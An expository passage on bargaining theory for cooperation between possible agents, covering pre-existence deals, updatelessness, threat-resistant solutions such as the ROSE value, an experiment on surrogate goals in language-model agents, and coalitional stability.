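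Losing certain partners does have a double effect if one act can help several agents at once. In the extreme case, an agent gives up x²/2 of its own utility once and raises everyone else's by x. With n partners, each agent then gives each partner n and makes a net gain of n²/2, so halving the number of partners cuts the gain to a quarter.

### A deal made before anyone exists

Armstrong compares this kind of trade with a deal made before the universe begins. He imagines disembodied negotiators, one for each utility function, who agree on the deal without knowing which agents will exist. This is a version of Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it.

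The negotiators could tell every agent to maximise u₁ + u₂. Armstrong objects that this creates a discontinuity. An agent with a one-in-a-billion chance of existing would have as strong a claim as an agent certain to exist, while an agent with no chance would presumably have no claim at all. He therefore has the negotiators maximise

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂

so that an agent's weight shrinks to nothing as its probability does. These are the prior weights of Harsanyi and Selten, used here to multiply utilities and not as exponents. Continuity alone doesn't justify them, because the square of the probability would also shrink smoothly to zero. But squares would violate Harsanyi and Selten's splitting axiom, because the two halves of a type would together weigh less than the whole.

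Under this early deal, Alice helps Bob until she is giving up p₂/p₁ units for each extra unit he gains. If both probabilities are q, this ratio is 1, however small q is. Every agent that turns out to exist is then willing to give up as much as 1 unit for each unit its counterpart gains, so there is no double decrease.

The early deal is good for Alice's aims when judged before she knows whether she exists. Bob exists and gives 1 with probability q, and Alice exists and gives up 1/2 with probability q, so the expected gain is q/2. Once she knows that she exists, she is certain to give up 1/2 but still receives 1 only with probability q. She then expects q − 1/2, a loss whenever q is below one half. The table compares this with the late deal, which agents make when they already know that they exist.

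| q | Gift in late deal | Value of late deal to an existing agent | Gift in early deal | Value of early deal judged beforehand | Value of early deal to an existing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 1 | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| 1/10 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.4 |

To see where the difference comes from, take q = 1/4 and list the four possible worlds under the early deal.

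| Who exists | Probability | Change in Alice's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/16 | +1/2 |
| Only Alice | 3/16 | −1/2 |
| Only Bob | 3/16 | +1 |
| Neither | 9/16 | 0 |

The average over all four worlds is 1/8, but it would be negative without the world that contains only Bob. The early deal is worth making only because Bob promotes Alice's aims in a world where she is absent.

Whether that benefits her depends on what she wants. If she wants there to be less suffering, Bob can reduce it whether or not she exists. If she wants to eat cake, he can do nothing for her in a world where she doesn't exist, so even her negotiator, going by her utility function, has no reason to accept the early deal at low odds.

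Armstrong also describes how to limit the deal to agents that exist. He multiplies each agent's utility by an indicator that is 1 if the agent exists and 0 if it doesn't. Alice then discounts Bob's gain by the probability that he exists, given that she does. If their existence is independent, this probability is q, so she gives q and the double decrease returns. Equal weights no longer cause a discontinuity, because an unlikely agent's utility rarely counts. Adding prior weights would favour the agents most likely to exist.

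The two approaches differ most when Alice and Bob can't both exist. Suppose a fair coin decides which one exists. With the indicators, neither gives the other anything. Under the early deal, whoever exists still gives 1 to the other's aims. Judged before the coin flip, the deal gains each side 1/4 on average, but the one that exists is certain to lose 1/2.

The early deal can also leave an agent worse off in expectation when the probabilities of existing are unequal. If Alice is certain to exist and Bob has a 50% chance of existing, the deal has her give 1/2 and him give 2. Her gift raises Bob's utility by 1/2 in every world, but his own gift lowers it by 2 if he exists. His expected change is −1/2, so his negotiator should refuse even before anyone exists. A weighted sum can therefore leave someone worse off even with prior weights. Armstrong also considers agents that join only if they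 expect to benefit. These agents treat no trade as the disagreement point. This rule protects them, but it shrinks the trading network and worsens any double decrease.

### The timing effect

The same conflict arises when everyone exists. Suppose Alice and Bob can divide a resource in any proportion, and a coin toss will determine how useful it is to each. The whole resource is worth 4 to Alice or 1 to Bob if the coin lands heads, and 1 to Alice or 4 to Bob if it lands tails. Without a deal, both get nothing.

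If Alice and Bob wait for the coin toss and then use the Nash solution, they split the resource equally. Alice gets 2 after heads and 0.5 after tails, an average of 1.25, and so does Bob. If they apply the Nash solution before the toss, they agree to give everything to whoever values it more, which is worth 2 to each on average. Under the utilitarian solution, they give everything to whoever values it more whether they decide before or after the toss, because that always produces the larger sum.

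In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) calls a rule *linear* if it gives everyone the same expected utility whether the group applies it before or after the uncertainty is resolved. He proved that any Pareto optimal linear rule is utilitarian, meaning it maximises a sum of utilities with fixed weights. A weaker condition, *concavity*, requires only that nobody expects to lose by deciding early. The only rules that satisfy concavity, Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives are the utilitarian and egalitarian ones. *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* (2022) completes the theorem about linear rules for two people, showing that if Pareto optimality is weakened slightly, the linear rules are exactly the utilitarian ones that break ties in an egalitarian way.

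Armstrong's p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ is a utilitarian rule of this kind, so the negotiators never need to revise their instructions. But consistency over time hurts whoever is unlucky. After heads, Bob gets nothing from the plan he agreed to, and he would now prefer an equal split. An Alice who exists under the early deal has a similar complaint.

In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) thinks a group should accept this drawback. When an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both select a fair coin toss and rank it above giving the item to either person directly. No one who maximises expected utility can have this preference, because the toss is worth the average of its two results, which can't exceed both.

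People usually defend the coin toss as fair. Peitler replies that fairness means giving both people equal consideration, which doesn't require equal prospects. Some of the toss's appeal comes from the feelings of people who watch it, so Peitler asks us to imagine a toss in secret. Some comes from fear of a biased arbitrator, but a theory of what an unbiased arbitrator should do can ignore that fear. Anyone who still prefers the toss must value equal chances for their own sake. This commits them to judging before the toss, because afterwards one person has the item and the other has nothing.

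Peitler recommends the *relative utilitarian solution*, which measures each agent's gain as a fraction of its largest possible gain and maximises the sum of these fractions. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution* (Baris, 2018) derives it by replacing independence in Nash's theorem with a weak form of linearity. The solution is scale-invariant. Unlike the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, it is also efficient when judged before a lottery determines which problem the bargainers face.

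However, agents keep the advantage of an early deal only if they keep the scale they would have used before the uncertainty was resolved. In the example of the coin and the resource, Alice's largest possible gain is 4 after heads and 1 after tails. If she and Bob rescaled their gains after the toss, every division of the resource would have the same total, and they would no longer have a reason to give it to the person who values it more.

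### Should an agent that exists honour the deal?

Armstrong thinks the timing doesn't matter. His argument starts from a puzzle called the counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary being that reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, someone who would pay can expect to gain $4,950 on average. An agent that sees the problem coming will therefore turn itself into one that pays, if it can.

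An agent that first hears of the game after the coin has landed on tails has no such incentive. It might pay for the sake of symmetry or some ideal of rationality, but it can't expect to profit. According to Armstrong, an agent considering a deal from before its own existence is always in this position. Alice could have gained by committing herself earlier, but she didn't exist then, so he compares the deal to insurance that always arrives too late.

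Armstrong applies the same reasoning to very brief uncertainty. Suppose Omega's demand depends on whether 17 × 19 is 323 instead of on a coin flip. You may not know the answer for a moment, and you could bind yourself to pay before working it out. He thinks you should check the multiplication instead.

The opposing view is that a good agent is *updateless*. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior probabilities and follows that policy whatever it later observes, even if it observes that it exists. An updateless Alice whose aims extend to worlds without her would give Bob 1 under the early deal, at any value of q. She doesn't need a chance to commit beforehand, because she already acts as she would have committed to act.

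Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) shows how hard this dispute is to settle. In its thought experiment, you are a machine that wants only paperclips. Omega has calculated that the millionth digit of pi is odd, so it has given you control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, a staples maximiser would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staples maximiser now asks you to hand over your universe, because before you knew the digit, you would have wanted a deal in which each of you did this for the other.

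In the discussion of the problem, one participant argued for refusing because both machines can calculate the digit, so both know that it cannot be even, and the staples maximiser has nothing to offer when it is odd. Another participant considered an earlier choice. Suppose that before you could calculate the digit, Omega had offered to replace you with a machine that would hand over control. Accepting would give you a 50% chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of a 50% chance of 10¹⁰, so it seems right to accept. But then it is strange that refusing should be right a moment later, when you have only done some arithmetic. Both participants were still unsure at the end what the machine should do.

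The paperclip maximiser might have existed before it knew the digit, and so might have had a chance to commit to the deal. Alice never had that chance, and whether this matters depends on what justifies a commitment. If a commitment is justified only by what someone could gain by making it, she is free to refuse. But she should honour the deal if the commitment's value shows which policy is best, and an agent should follow the best policy whether or not it had a chance to commit. Armstrong adds that humans are not ideal updateless agents, so even if such agents ought to honour these deals, we don't have to, and neither do the agents we build.

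Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) also gives practical reasons for caution. Soto accepts that being updateless is right for an agent that only wants to do well by its prior. But he expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they can get stuck acting on a bad prior and partly because they may fail to coordinate. Both problems are serious for deals about existence, which require a prior over every kind of agent that might have existed. If Alice and Bob have different priors, they will also use different weights and lose part of the gains.

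Some moral philosophers also prefer to judge from the standpoint of those who exist. *Equality for Prospective People* (Voorhoeve, 2021) defends an egalitarian view that assesses a person's prospects given that they exist and ignores their chance of coming into existence. The theory covers choices in which the number of people is fixed but their identities are not. By its standard, the early deal offers Alice q − 1/2, not q/2. This is a natural way to assess what is good *for* Alice, but it is less compelling if her utility function measures something impersonal, such as the amount of suffering in the universe.

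Armstrong allows three exceptions to his view. An agent may benefit from accepting the early deal if it might be a simulation that someone is running before the real agent exists, if a large network of other agents enforces such deals, or if all possible worlds are real and the agent cares about the ones in which it never existed. He regards the last case as ordinary acausal trade because he sees no philosophical difference between another world and a disconnected part of our own.

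The last exception also applies to a single universe if it is large enough. Such a universe might contain a vast number of paired rooms, where the first room in each pair holds an agent of Alice's type with probability q and the second holds one of Bob's type with probability q, all independently. If Alice cares about what happens in every room, gifts from Bobs who have no Alice beside them help her too. What she gives up through her own gift is negligible compared with the total, so the average gain per pair from gifts of 1 is q/2, the same figure her negotiator would have calculated before anyone existed. An Alice who cares about every room would therefore choose the early deal even though she knows that she exists.

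### When existing is evidence about others

That agreement between early and late judgements depends on Alice's existence being independent of Bob's. If whatever produced Alice tends to produce similar agents everywhere, her existence is evidence that her type is common and Bob's is rare.

Treutlein models this with a very large number of agents of two types, each type with a prior probability of one half. Once an agent knows its own type, it thinks that any other agent is of the other type with probability s, which is at most one half. Agents have the same options as in the earlier example of a common type and a rare one, so the utility an agent produces for a type is the square root of the resources it spends on that type. Now *a* is the utility an agent produces for its own type, and *b* is the utility it produces for the other.

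Without a deal, each type expects 1 − s from a randomly chosen agent. With a deal, it expects (1 − s)a + sb. The situation is symmetric, so the Nash solution maximises this expression, which makes the ratio of b to a equal to the odds of the other type, s/(1 − s). The gain, as a fraction of what the type would get without a deal, is

√(1 + (s/(1 − s))²) − 1

For small s, this is approximately half the square of the odds. The double decrease therefore reappears, even in a very large universe.

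Treutlein then replaces the square root with a logarithm and gives each agent a billion units of resources. The agents now divide their resources in proportion to the probabilities, so they spend a share s on the other type.

| Probability of the other type | Share given, square root | Gain, square root | Share given, logarithm | Gain, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
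| 1/4 | 10% | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |

Between the top row and the bottom, the gain falls by a factor of almost 70 with square roots and by a factor of 10 with logarithms. A logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens, so an agent that gives away a tenth of its billion units loses only 0.5% of the utility it produces for its own type. The same tenth produces 89% of the utility the whole billion would have produced for the other type.

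These returns also affect how much the timing of the deal matters. Before any agent knew its type, the two types would have had equal claims, and every agent would have agreed to split its resources evenly. If an agent now knows its type and assigns the other type a probability of 1/4, then with square-root returns the even split leaves its type 6% worse off than no deal. At a probability of 1/10, the loss is 21%. With logarithmic returns, the even split still brings gains of 29% and 7% at those probabilities, nearly as much as the 30% and 9% that the agents could get by taking their knowledge into account. An agent with logarithmic returns therefore has little reason to care which standpoint is correct, unless it assigns the other type a probability below about 3%, at which point the even split harms it too.

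The percentages for the logarithmic case depend on the amount of resources, because Treutlein's scale sets the value of a single unit at zero. With a hundred units per agent instead of a billion, the gains are 70%, 17% and 3%.

Treutlein takes the logarithmic case from the "Paretotopia" of Eric Drexler, a researcher on emerging technologies. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), Drexler argued that if technology made humanity a thousand times richer, fighting over the proceeds would make little sense. Suppose two parties with equal resources and logarithmic utility can cooperate to increase their total resources by 50%. Each gains 0.41 in utility if they share equally, while a party that takes 90% of the new total gains 0.99. Demanding 90% is then worth the risk even with a 59% chance that the demand wrecks the deal and leaves both where they started. If cooperation would instead multiply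 the total by 1,000, the gains are 6.9 for an equal share and 7.5 for 90%, so a chance of breakdown above 8% makes the demand a mistake.

When the first units of a resource matter most, almost any deal captures most of the available gain, so the exact shares matter less. Drexler applied this argument to people and states that know of each other's existence. It also explains why doubt about whether a counterpart exists does less damage in Treutlein's logarithmic model, since the exact probabilities matter less too.

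A later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), points out limits to the model. Under logarithmic utility, going from $100 million to $200 million a year is worth as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000, but most people who now have $100,000 would care far more about the smaller step. This strengthens Drexler's case, because people would gain even less from being greedy after a windfall. But some people want higher status than others or power over them, which weakens his case because greater total wealth can't give that to everyone.

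Some possible agents also have no diminishing returns. A paperclip maximiser, for example, values the billionth paperclip as much as the first. If both of Treutlein's types were like this and equally good at serving either type's goal, they would gain nothing from trade, whatever the odds and whenever they made the deal.

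## What if an agent threatens the others, or a group makes its own deal?

In most of the deals so far, the disagreement point has been the outcome when agents simply pursue their own aims. But an agent can also try to make failing to agree worse for the other side. Suppose Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice could spend 1 of her units on sabotage that lowers Bob's utility by 2 but does nothing for her own aims. If Bob believes that she will do this whenever they fail to agree, the disagreement point moves from (10, 3.16) to (9, 1.16). Under the Nash solution, they then reach a deal without any sabotage taking place, and Alice gets 12.4 instead of 11.3, while Bob gets 3.2 instead of 3.8.

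Harsanyi and Selten distinguished bargaining with *fixed threats*, where the situation determines what happens without a deal, from bargaining with *variable threats*, where each side can commit in advance to how it will retaliate. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) points out that Harsanyi and Selten's own solution covers only fixed threats, as does Myerson's. So if agents can harm one another, someone still has to choose the disagreement point.

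### Nash's threat game

In 1953, Nash proposed letting the agents choose what happens if talks fail. Each commits to an action it will take in that case, knowing that the Nash solution will then divide the gains over what those actions would produce. The *threat point* is the equilibrium of this game, where neither agent could improve its final share by committing to a different action.

Treutlein gives an example in which each agent can either help the other or pursue its own aims, and agent 2 can also attack. The table shows the utilities of agents 1 and 2.

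| | Agent 2 helps | Agent 2 keeps to its aims | Agent 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 helps | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Agent 1 keeps to its aims | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without the attack, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by keeping to its own aims, so without a deal they get (3, 3). With (3, 3) as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is (4, 4), where both help.

In the threat game, agent 2 commits to the attack. Carrying it out would leave agent 2 one unit worse off than at (3, 3) and agent 1 six units worse off. The threat point is therefore (−3, 2), and the Nash solution maximises (u₁ + 3)(u₂ − 2). The solution is a lottery with a one-quarter chance that both help and a three-quarters chance that only agent 1 does, which gives agent 1 a utility of 2.5 and agent 2 4.75. Measured from the threat point, agent 1 gains 5.5 and agent 2 only 2.75, but agent 1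 still ends up worse off than if both had simply pursued their own aims, which would have given it 3.

Nash supported this approach with two more axioms. Under the first, an agent never gains by giving up fallback actions. A rule that always starts from the equilibrium violates this axiom, because agent 2 could raise its payoff from 4 to 4.75 by giving up every fallback except the attack. Under the second, for each agent, there is some way to restrict both sides to one fallback each without making that agent better off.

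These axioms, together with Nash's earlier ones, determine the outcome in the example. If the attack is agent 2's only fallback, agent 2 gets at least 4.75 whichever fallback agent 1 uses, so it must get at least that much when it has all its options. By the same reasoning, agent 1 can secure at least 2.5 by keeping to its own aims. Since (2.5, 4.75) is Pareto optimal, neither can get more.

This requires agent 2 to commit to an attack it would rather not carry out. Treutlein doubts that humans can always do this credibly, and thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. He expects threats to matter even less in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), where nobody issues any. But nobody negotiates in ECL either, and he still finds bargaining theory relevant to it. He also proves that agents who treat their choices as evidence about each other could settle on the threat-based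 outcome, because it gives each of them at least as much as it could get by acting alone against the other's threat. Agent 1, for example, gets 2.5 from that outcome, but would get −3 if agent 2 attacked.

### What a threat is worth in money

If the agents can pay each other, a simple formula shows how much a threat is worth. Kalai and Kalai split any two-player game into two parts. In the shared part, both players get the average of their payoffs. In the contest, each gets half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. For payoffs A and B,

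(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2)

The *coco value*, short for cooperative-competitive value, is the best possible result of the shared part plus the result of the contest when both sides play as well as they can.

In one of their examples, the first player can either do nothing or give up $1 so that the second gains $3. The best result of the shared part is $1 each. In the contest, the first player does nothing and the two tie. The first player therefore makes the sacrifice and the second pays $2 in return, leaving each with $1. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) contains a less even example. The best joint outcome gives one player 600 and the other 80, an average of 340. The contest adds 100 to the first player's share and takes 100 from the second's, so the first pays the second 160 and they end up with 440 and 240.

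Suppose that the utilities in Treutlein's example are dollars. The best joint outcome is still for both agents to help, which gives them $4 each. In the contest, agent 2 attacks and comes out $5 ahead, so agent 1 pays agent 2 half of that, or $2.50. The coco value is $1.50 for agent 1 and $6.50 for agent 2.

Kalai and Kalai report that for two players who can pay each other and know the whole game, the main solutions with variable threats, including those of Nash, Raiffa and Selten, agree with the coco value. They also derive the value from axioms of efficiency, fairness and stability. They extend it to players with private information, but only where the relevant facts come to light after the game, so the extension does not cover uncertainty about whether an agent exists in a room that nobody else can observe.

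*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes the contest as one in which each side maximises its own utility minus the other's, so hurting the opponent by a dollar is as useful as earning one. Agent 2's coco value would rise from $6.50 to $11.50 if its attack did $10 more damage. Agents that expect to bargain this way have a reason to develop ever more destructive weapons, even if they hope never to use them.

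### Removing the reward for destruction

Treutlein suggests that the *ROSE value* ("random-order surplus extraction"), which the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor proposed in 2022, may be relevant here. Like the coco value, it starts with half of the largest total that the two players can produce. It then adds half the difference between what each could extract from the other by moving first.

Suppose agent 1 moves first and commits to its own aims. If agent 2 then helps, they produce $7 together. Agent 2 could get $3 by keeping to its own aims, so agent 1 has to leave it at least $3 and can keep $4. Agent 2 can also extract $4 by committing first to its own aims. These amounts are equal, so they cancel, and each agent gets $4, half of the best total of $8.

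Committing to the attack does not help agent 2. The total is then at most −$1, and agent 1 would get −$3 without a payment, so agent 2 can extract only $2. A worse attack lowers the total and agent 1's fallback by the same amount, so the $2 doesn't change. The next table compares the rules in this example. The coco and ROSE values assume the agents can pay each other, while the two versions of the Nash solution do not.

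| Rule | Payoffs | Payoffs if the attack did 10 more damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, starting from own aims | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Nash, starting from the threat point | 2.5, 4.75 | 2, 5 |
| Coco value | 1.5, 6.5 | −3.5, 11.5 |
| ROSE value | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

Diffractor proves a general version of this for any number of players. Suppose every player gets buttons that destroy other players' utility, and pressing them neither lowers the presser's own utility nor rules out any other action. Everyone's ROSE value stays the same, however much damage the buttons can do. Every player also gets at least what it could guarantee by itself. In the special case where one of two players can do nothing except pay, Diffractor shows that the ROSE value is the only one that resists such buttons and meets four other conditions, one of which is that the player who acts never loses by having more options.

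The proof covers only harm that falls equally on everything the victim might do, which excludes *conditional threats*, which punish only some responses. Suppose that agent 2 can pursue its own aims and also set a trap. If agent 1 helps, they get the usual (2, 5), but if agent 1 keeps to its own aims, it gets −3 instead of 3. Agent 1's best reply is now to help for a payoff of 2. Since they produce 7 in total, agent 2 can extract 5 instead of 4. The ROSE values become 3.5 for agent 1 and 4.5 for agent 2. Conditional threats can therefore still benefit the agent that makes them, but the benefit no longer grows with the damage threatened, because agent 1 avoids the trap anyway.

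A solution that resists threats can also give little reward for helping. In the example where one player can give up $1 so that the other gains $3, the ROSE value only repays the first player's $1, while the second keeps the other $2. Under the same rule, a baker could charge only a cent for a loaf he would otherwise throw away. If he agreed on a price before baking, the customer would have to cover his ingredients, but he would still barely make a profit.

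Diffractor also applies the idea to bargaining without money. With Shapley's weights, the Nash solution equalises the agents' weighted gains over the disagreement point. A ROSE point instead equalises their weighted shortfalls from the most each could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point, again with weights that make the outcome efficient. For the cake that Alice and Bob divide, this gives Alice 0.56, compared with 0.67 under the Nash solution. If Alice could arrange for Bob to end up at −1 instead of 0 when talks fail, the Nash solution would raise her share to 0.89. The ROSE point would still give her 0.56, because the most each could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point would not change.

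The disagreement point still matters when it limits demands. If Bob had a job offer worth 0.5 to fall back on, Alice could ask for at most three quarters of the cake, and her share at the ROSE point would fall to 0.40. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE points, so the agents still have to choose among them.

### Redirecting a threat

A different approach is to accept that threats will happen and try to make them harmless. Suppose Bob runs a business and lets an AI agent make decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could give his agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that exists only to attract threats. For example, the agent might care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead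 and be just as likely to get her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can follow such a goal. They built 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. They wanted the modified model to give in to money-burning threats exactly as often as the original model gave in to ordinary ones, without becoming more likely to give in to pointless ones. They estimated these probabilities from 20 answers per scenario.

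They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour. The third used three separate prompts: one to detect a threat to burn money, one to translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and one to ask for a response to the translation. The last prompt did not mention surrogate goals, so nothing in it indicated that the original threat was harmless to the user. The fourth was the same as the third, except that a fine-tuned model did the translating.

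Fine-tuning reproduced the original behaviour most closely, followed closely by the three-step method. The simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat, so a surrogate goal should make no difference. The three-step method changed the models' probability of acting by about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The simple prompt changed it by slightly more than 5 points when the models could reason before answering, and by more than 10 when they could not.

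Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on performance in tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse, mainly because the model refused more questions.

The models are old by current standards, and the fine-tuning used only GPT-3.5, with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. The three-step method produced valid answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios because GPT-3.5 refused to translate many of the threats. Some models initially refused to give in to any threat, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions to get varied behaviour. The ranking of the methods is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

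A surrogate goal also works only if Alice believes Bob's agent has it. Even then, an agent that cares equally about both threats gives her no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this might backfire if Alice doesn't notice the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues point out another difficulty with third parties, since an ordinary threat may affect them in ways that burning money would not.

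### When two agents do better without the third

Agents that never threaten each other may still refuse a deal because some of them can make a better one among themselves. An outcome is *coalitionally stable* if no subgroup could make its own deal that all its members would prefer. The *core* is the set of all such outcomes. The Nash solution satisfies Lensberg's multilateral stability, but this is a weaker condition because subgroups can't withdraw their own resources.

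Treutlein shows that the Nash solution can fail this stronger test. In his example, three agents each choose whom to serve, or divide their effort between the options. Each agent's utility is the sum of what all three produce for it.

| Choice | Produced for agents 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 serves itself | 3, 0, 0 |
| Agent 2 serves itself | 0, 3, 0 |
| Agent 1 or 2 serves the pair | 2.5, 2.5, 0 |
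| Agent 1 or 2 serves everyone | 2, 2, 2 |
| Agent 3 serves itself | 0, 0, 3 |
| Agent 3 serves agents 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

If all three agents serve only themselves, each gets 3. From this starting point, the Nash solution has agents 1 and 2 put two thirds of their effort into serving everyone and the rest into serving the pair, while agent 3 serves only itself. Agents 1 and 2 then get 4.33 each, and agent 3 gets 5.67. But agents 1 and 2 would get 5 each if they ignored agent 3 and served the pair, so both would rather leave the deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same problem, because it also gives the largest gain to agent 3.

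The outcome (5, 5, 3) is stable, but it gives agent 3 no more than it would have had alone. The same is true of every stable outcome, because agent 3 is bad at repaying the others. If agent 1 or 2 diverts some effort from the pair to everyone, they each lose half a unit for every two units that agent 3 gains. Agent 3 would have to give up three units to make up for that half unit.

Agent 3 could use the same numbers to complain. If agents 1 and 2 both served everyone, each would lose 1 compared with serving only the pair, and agent 3 would gain 4. A rule based on total benefit would favour this. Requiring stability instead lets agents 1 and 2 keep what they can secure without agent 3.

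### What a group expects from outsiders

Whether a group can do better alone may depend on what everyone else does after it leaves. Treutlein's second example has the following options.

| Choice | Produced for agents 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 serves itself | 5, 0, 5 |
| Agent 2 serves itself | 0, 5, 5 |
| Agent 1 or 2 serves a goal that the two share | 4, 4, 0 |
| Agent 1 or 2 serves everyone | 3, 3, 6 |
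| Agent 3 serves itself | 0, 0, 5 |

If everyone pursues their own aims, the result is (5, 5, 15). Agent 3 does so well because it happens to benefit when agents 1 and 2 serve themselves. If agents 1 and 2 serve everyone instead, all three do better, at (6, 6, 17). But agents 1 and 2 can get 8 each by serving the goal they share, which leaves agent 3 with 5.

Suppose any agent or group thinking of leaving expects the others to pursue their own individual aims. Agent 3 then expects 15 without a deal and will accept nothing less. But agents 1 and 2 will leave together unless at least one of them devotes itself entirely to the shared goal, and if one does, agent 3 gets at most 10. The core is therefore empty. This is a serious problem for using (5, 5, 15) as the disagreement point, because agents 1 and 2 will leave any deal that gives every agent at least that much.

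Agent 3's mistake is to expect that the other two won't cooperate with each other. Treutlein therefore assumes that outsiders may make any deal that is Pareto optimal for some group they belong to, and that those who leave expect the worst of these deals. This rules out actions whose only purpose is to hurt someone. He proves that, under this assumption, a stable outcome always exists if utilities add up across agents, as they do in both examples. Agent 3 can now count on only 5, and (8, 8, 5) is stable.

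The proof builds on a theorem that Herbert Scarf published in 1967. Suppose there are three agents and a list with one utility for each, and any two agents could secure their own utilities on the list by working together. Each agent belongs to two pairs, so it can split its effort equally between what it would do in each. Because utilities add up, these half-efforts together give everyone at least the utility on the list, so the full group can match any list that all three pairs could secure. Treutlein shows that the same averaging works for other overlapping groups, so by Scarf's theorem the core isn't empty.

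Additivity is essential here. Suppose instead that three agents can divide a dollar, and any two can outvote the third and take all of it. However they divide it, some pair gets less than a dollar in total and could do better by leaving.

Even when stable outcomes exist, the agents need a rule for choosing one. Treutlein suggests a new disagreement point, which gives each agent the best it can get alone when outsiders respond in the worst way that his assumption allows. He says that this leads to a stable solution, but it doesn't in two of his own examples. In the first, the disagreement point stays at (3, 3, 3), so the solution is as unstable as before. In the second, the new disagreement point is (5, 5, 5) and the Nash solution from there is (7, 7, 11), but agents 1 and 2 can still get 8 each by leaving. Choosing a disagreement point that is already in the core guarantees stability, but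 it largely assumes an answer to which stable outcome is fair.

### Rewarding contributions

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a share based on what an agent adds to a group. If the agents join one by one, each raises the total that the group can produce by some amount. An agent's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders of joining.

Suppose that the agents in Treutlein's first example can pay each other. Each can produce 3 alone. Agents 1 and 2 can produce 10 together, either of them can produce 7 with agent 3, and all three can produce 15. Agent 3 adds 3 if it arrives first, 4 if it arrives second and 5 if it arrives last, so its Shapley value is 4. The other two get 5.5 each.

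Agents 1 and 2 serve everyone, which would give the three agents (4, 4, 7), and agent 3 then pays each of the others 1.5. This outcome is stable because no pair could produce as much by itself as its members now receive. All three benefit from a deal here only because agent 3 can pay the others. Without payments, it could repay them only by serving them, at three times the cost.

The Shapley value isn't always stable. If any two of three agents can take a whole dollar, the Shapley value gives each agent a third, but any two could do better by leaving and splitting the dollar between themselves.

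Nash, Shapley and Harsanyi developed a version of the calculation in which an agent's value reflects its ability to threaten others as well as what it can produce, and *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives axioms for it. This version measures a group's worth by its coco value in a game against everyone else. In Treutlein's first example, it gives agents 1 and 2 a payoff of 5.67 each and agent 3 a payoff of 3.67.

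Diffractor tried to extend the ROSE value to larger groups in the same way, but found that a player could end up with less than it could guarantee alone. The counterexample is a group house with a bomb that explodes unless someone puts a dollar in it. Diffractor treats the bomb as a player that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. Almost every group prefers to have the bomb on the other side, so that its own members don't have to pay the dollar. The bomb's value is therefore close to −1, even though it could guarantee itself 0 by exploding. The final definition of the ROSE value uses a different calculation to avoid this.

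### Threats as limits

Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, treat what a group can get alone differently from what an individual can get. Their rule still subtracts each individual's disagreement utility and maximises the product of the gains, but it only considers outcomes that no group would reject. A group rejects an outcome if it has an alternative that would make all its members better off. With N for the set of agents and equal weights, the rule is:

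maximise the product of (xⱼ − dⱼ) over all j in N, among the outcomes x that no group rejects

A group's alternative therefore matters only if the group would use it. In Treutlein's first example, the Nash solution gives agents 1 and 2 a payoff of 4.33 each. If they could get only 4.2 each by leaving, their alternative would not change the outcome. This resembles the principle that an individual's outside option has no effect if it is worse than the deal on offer.

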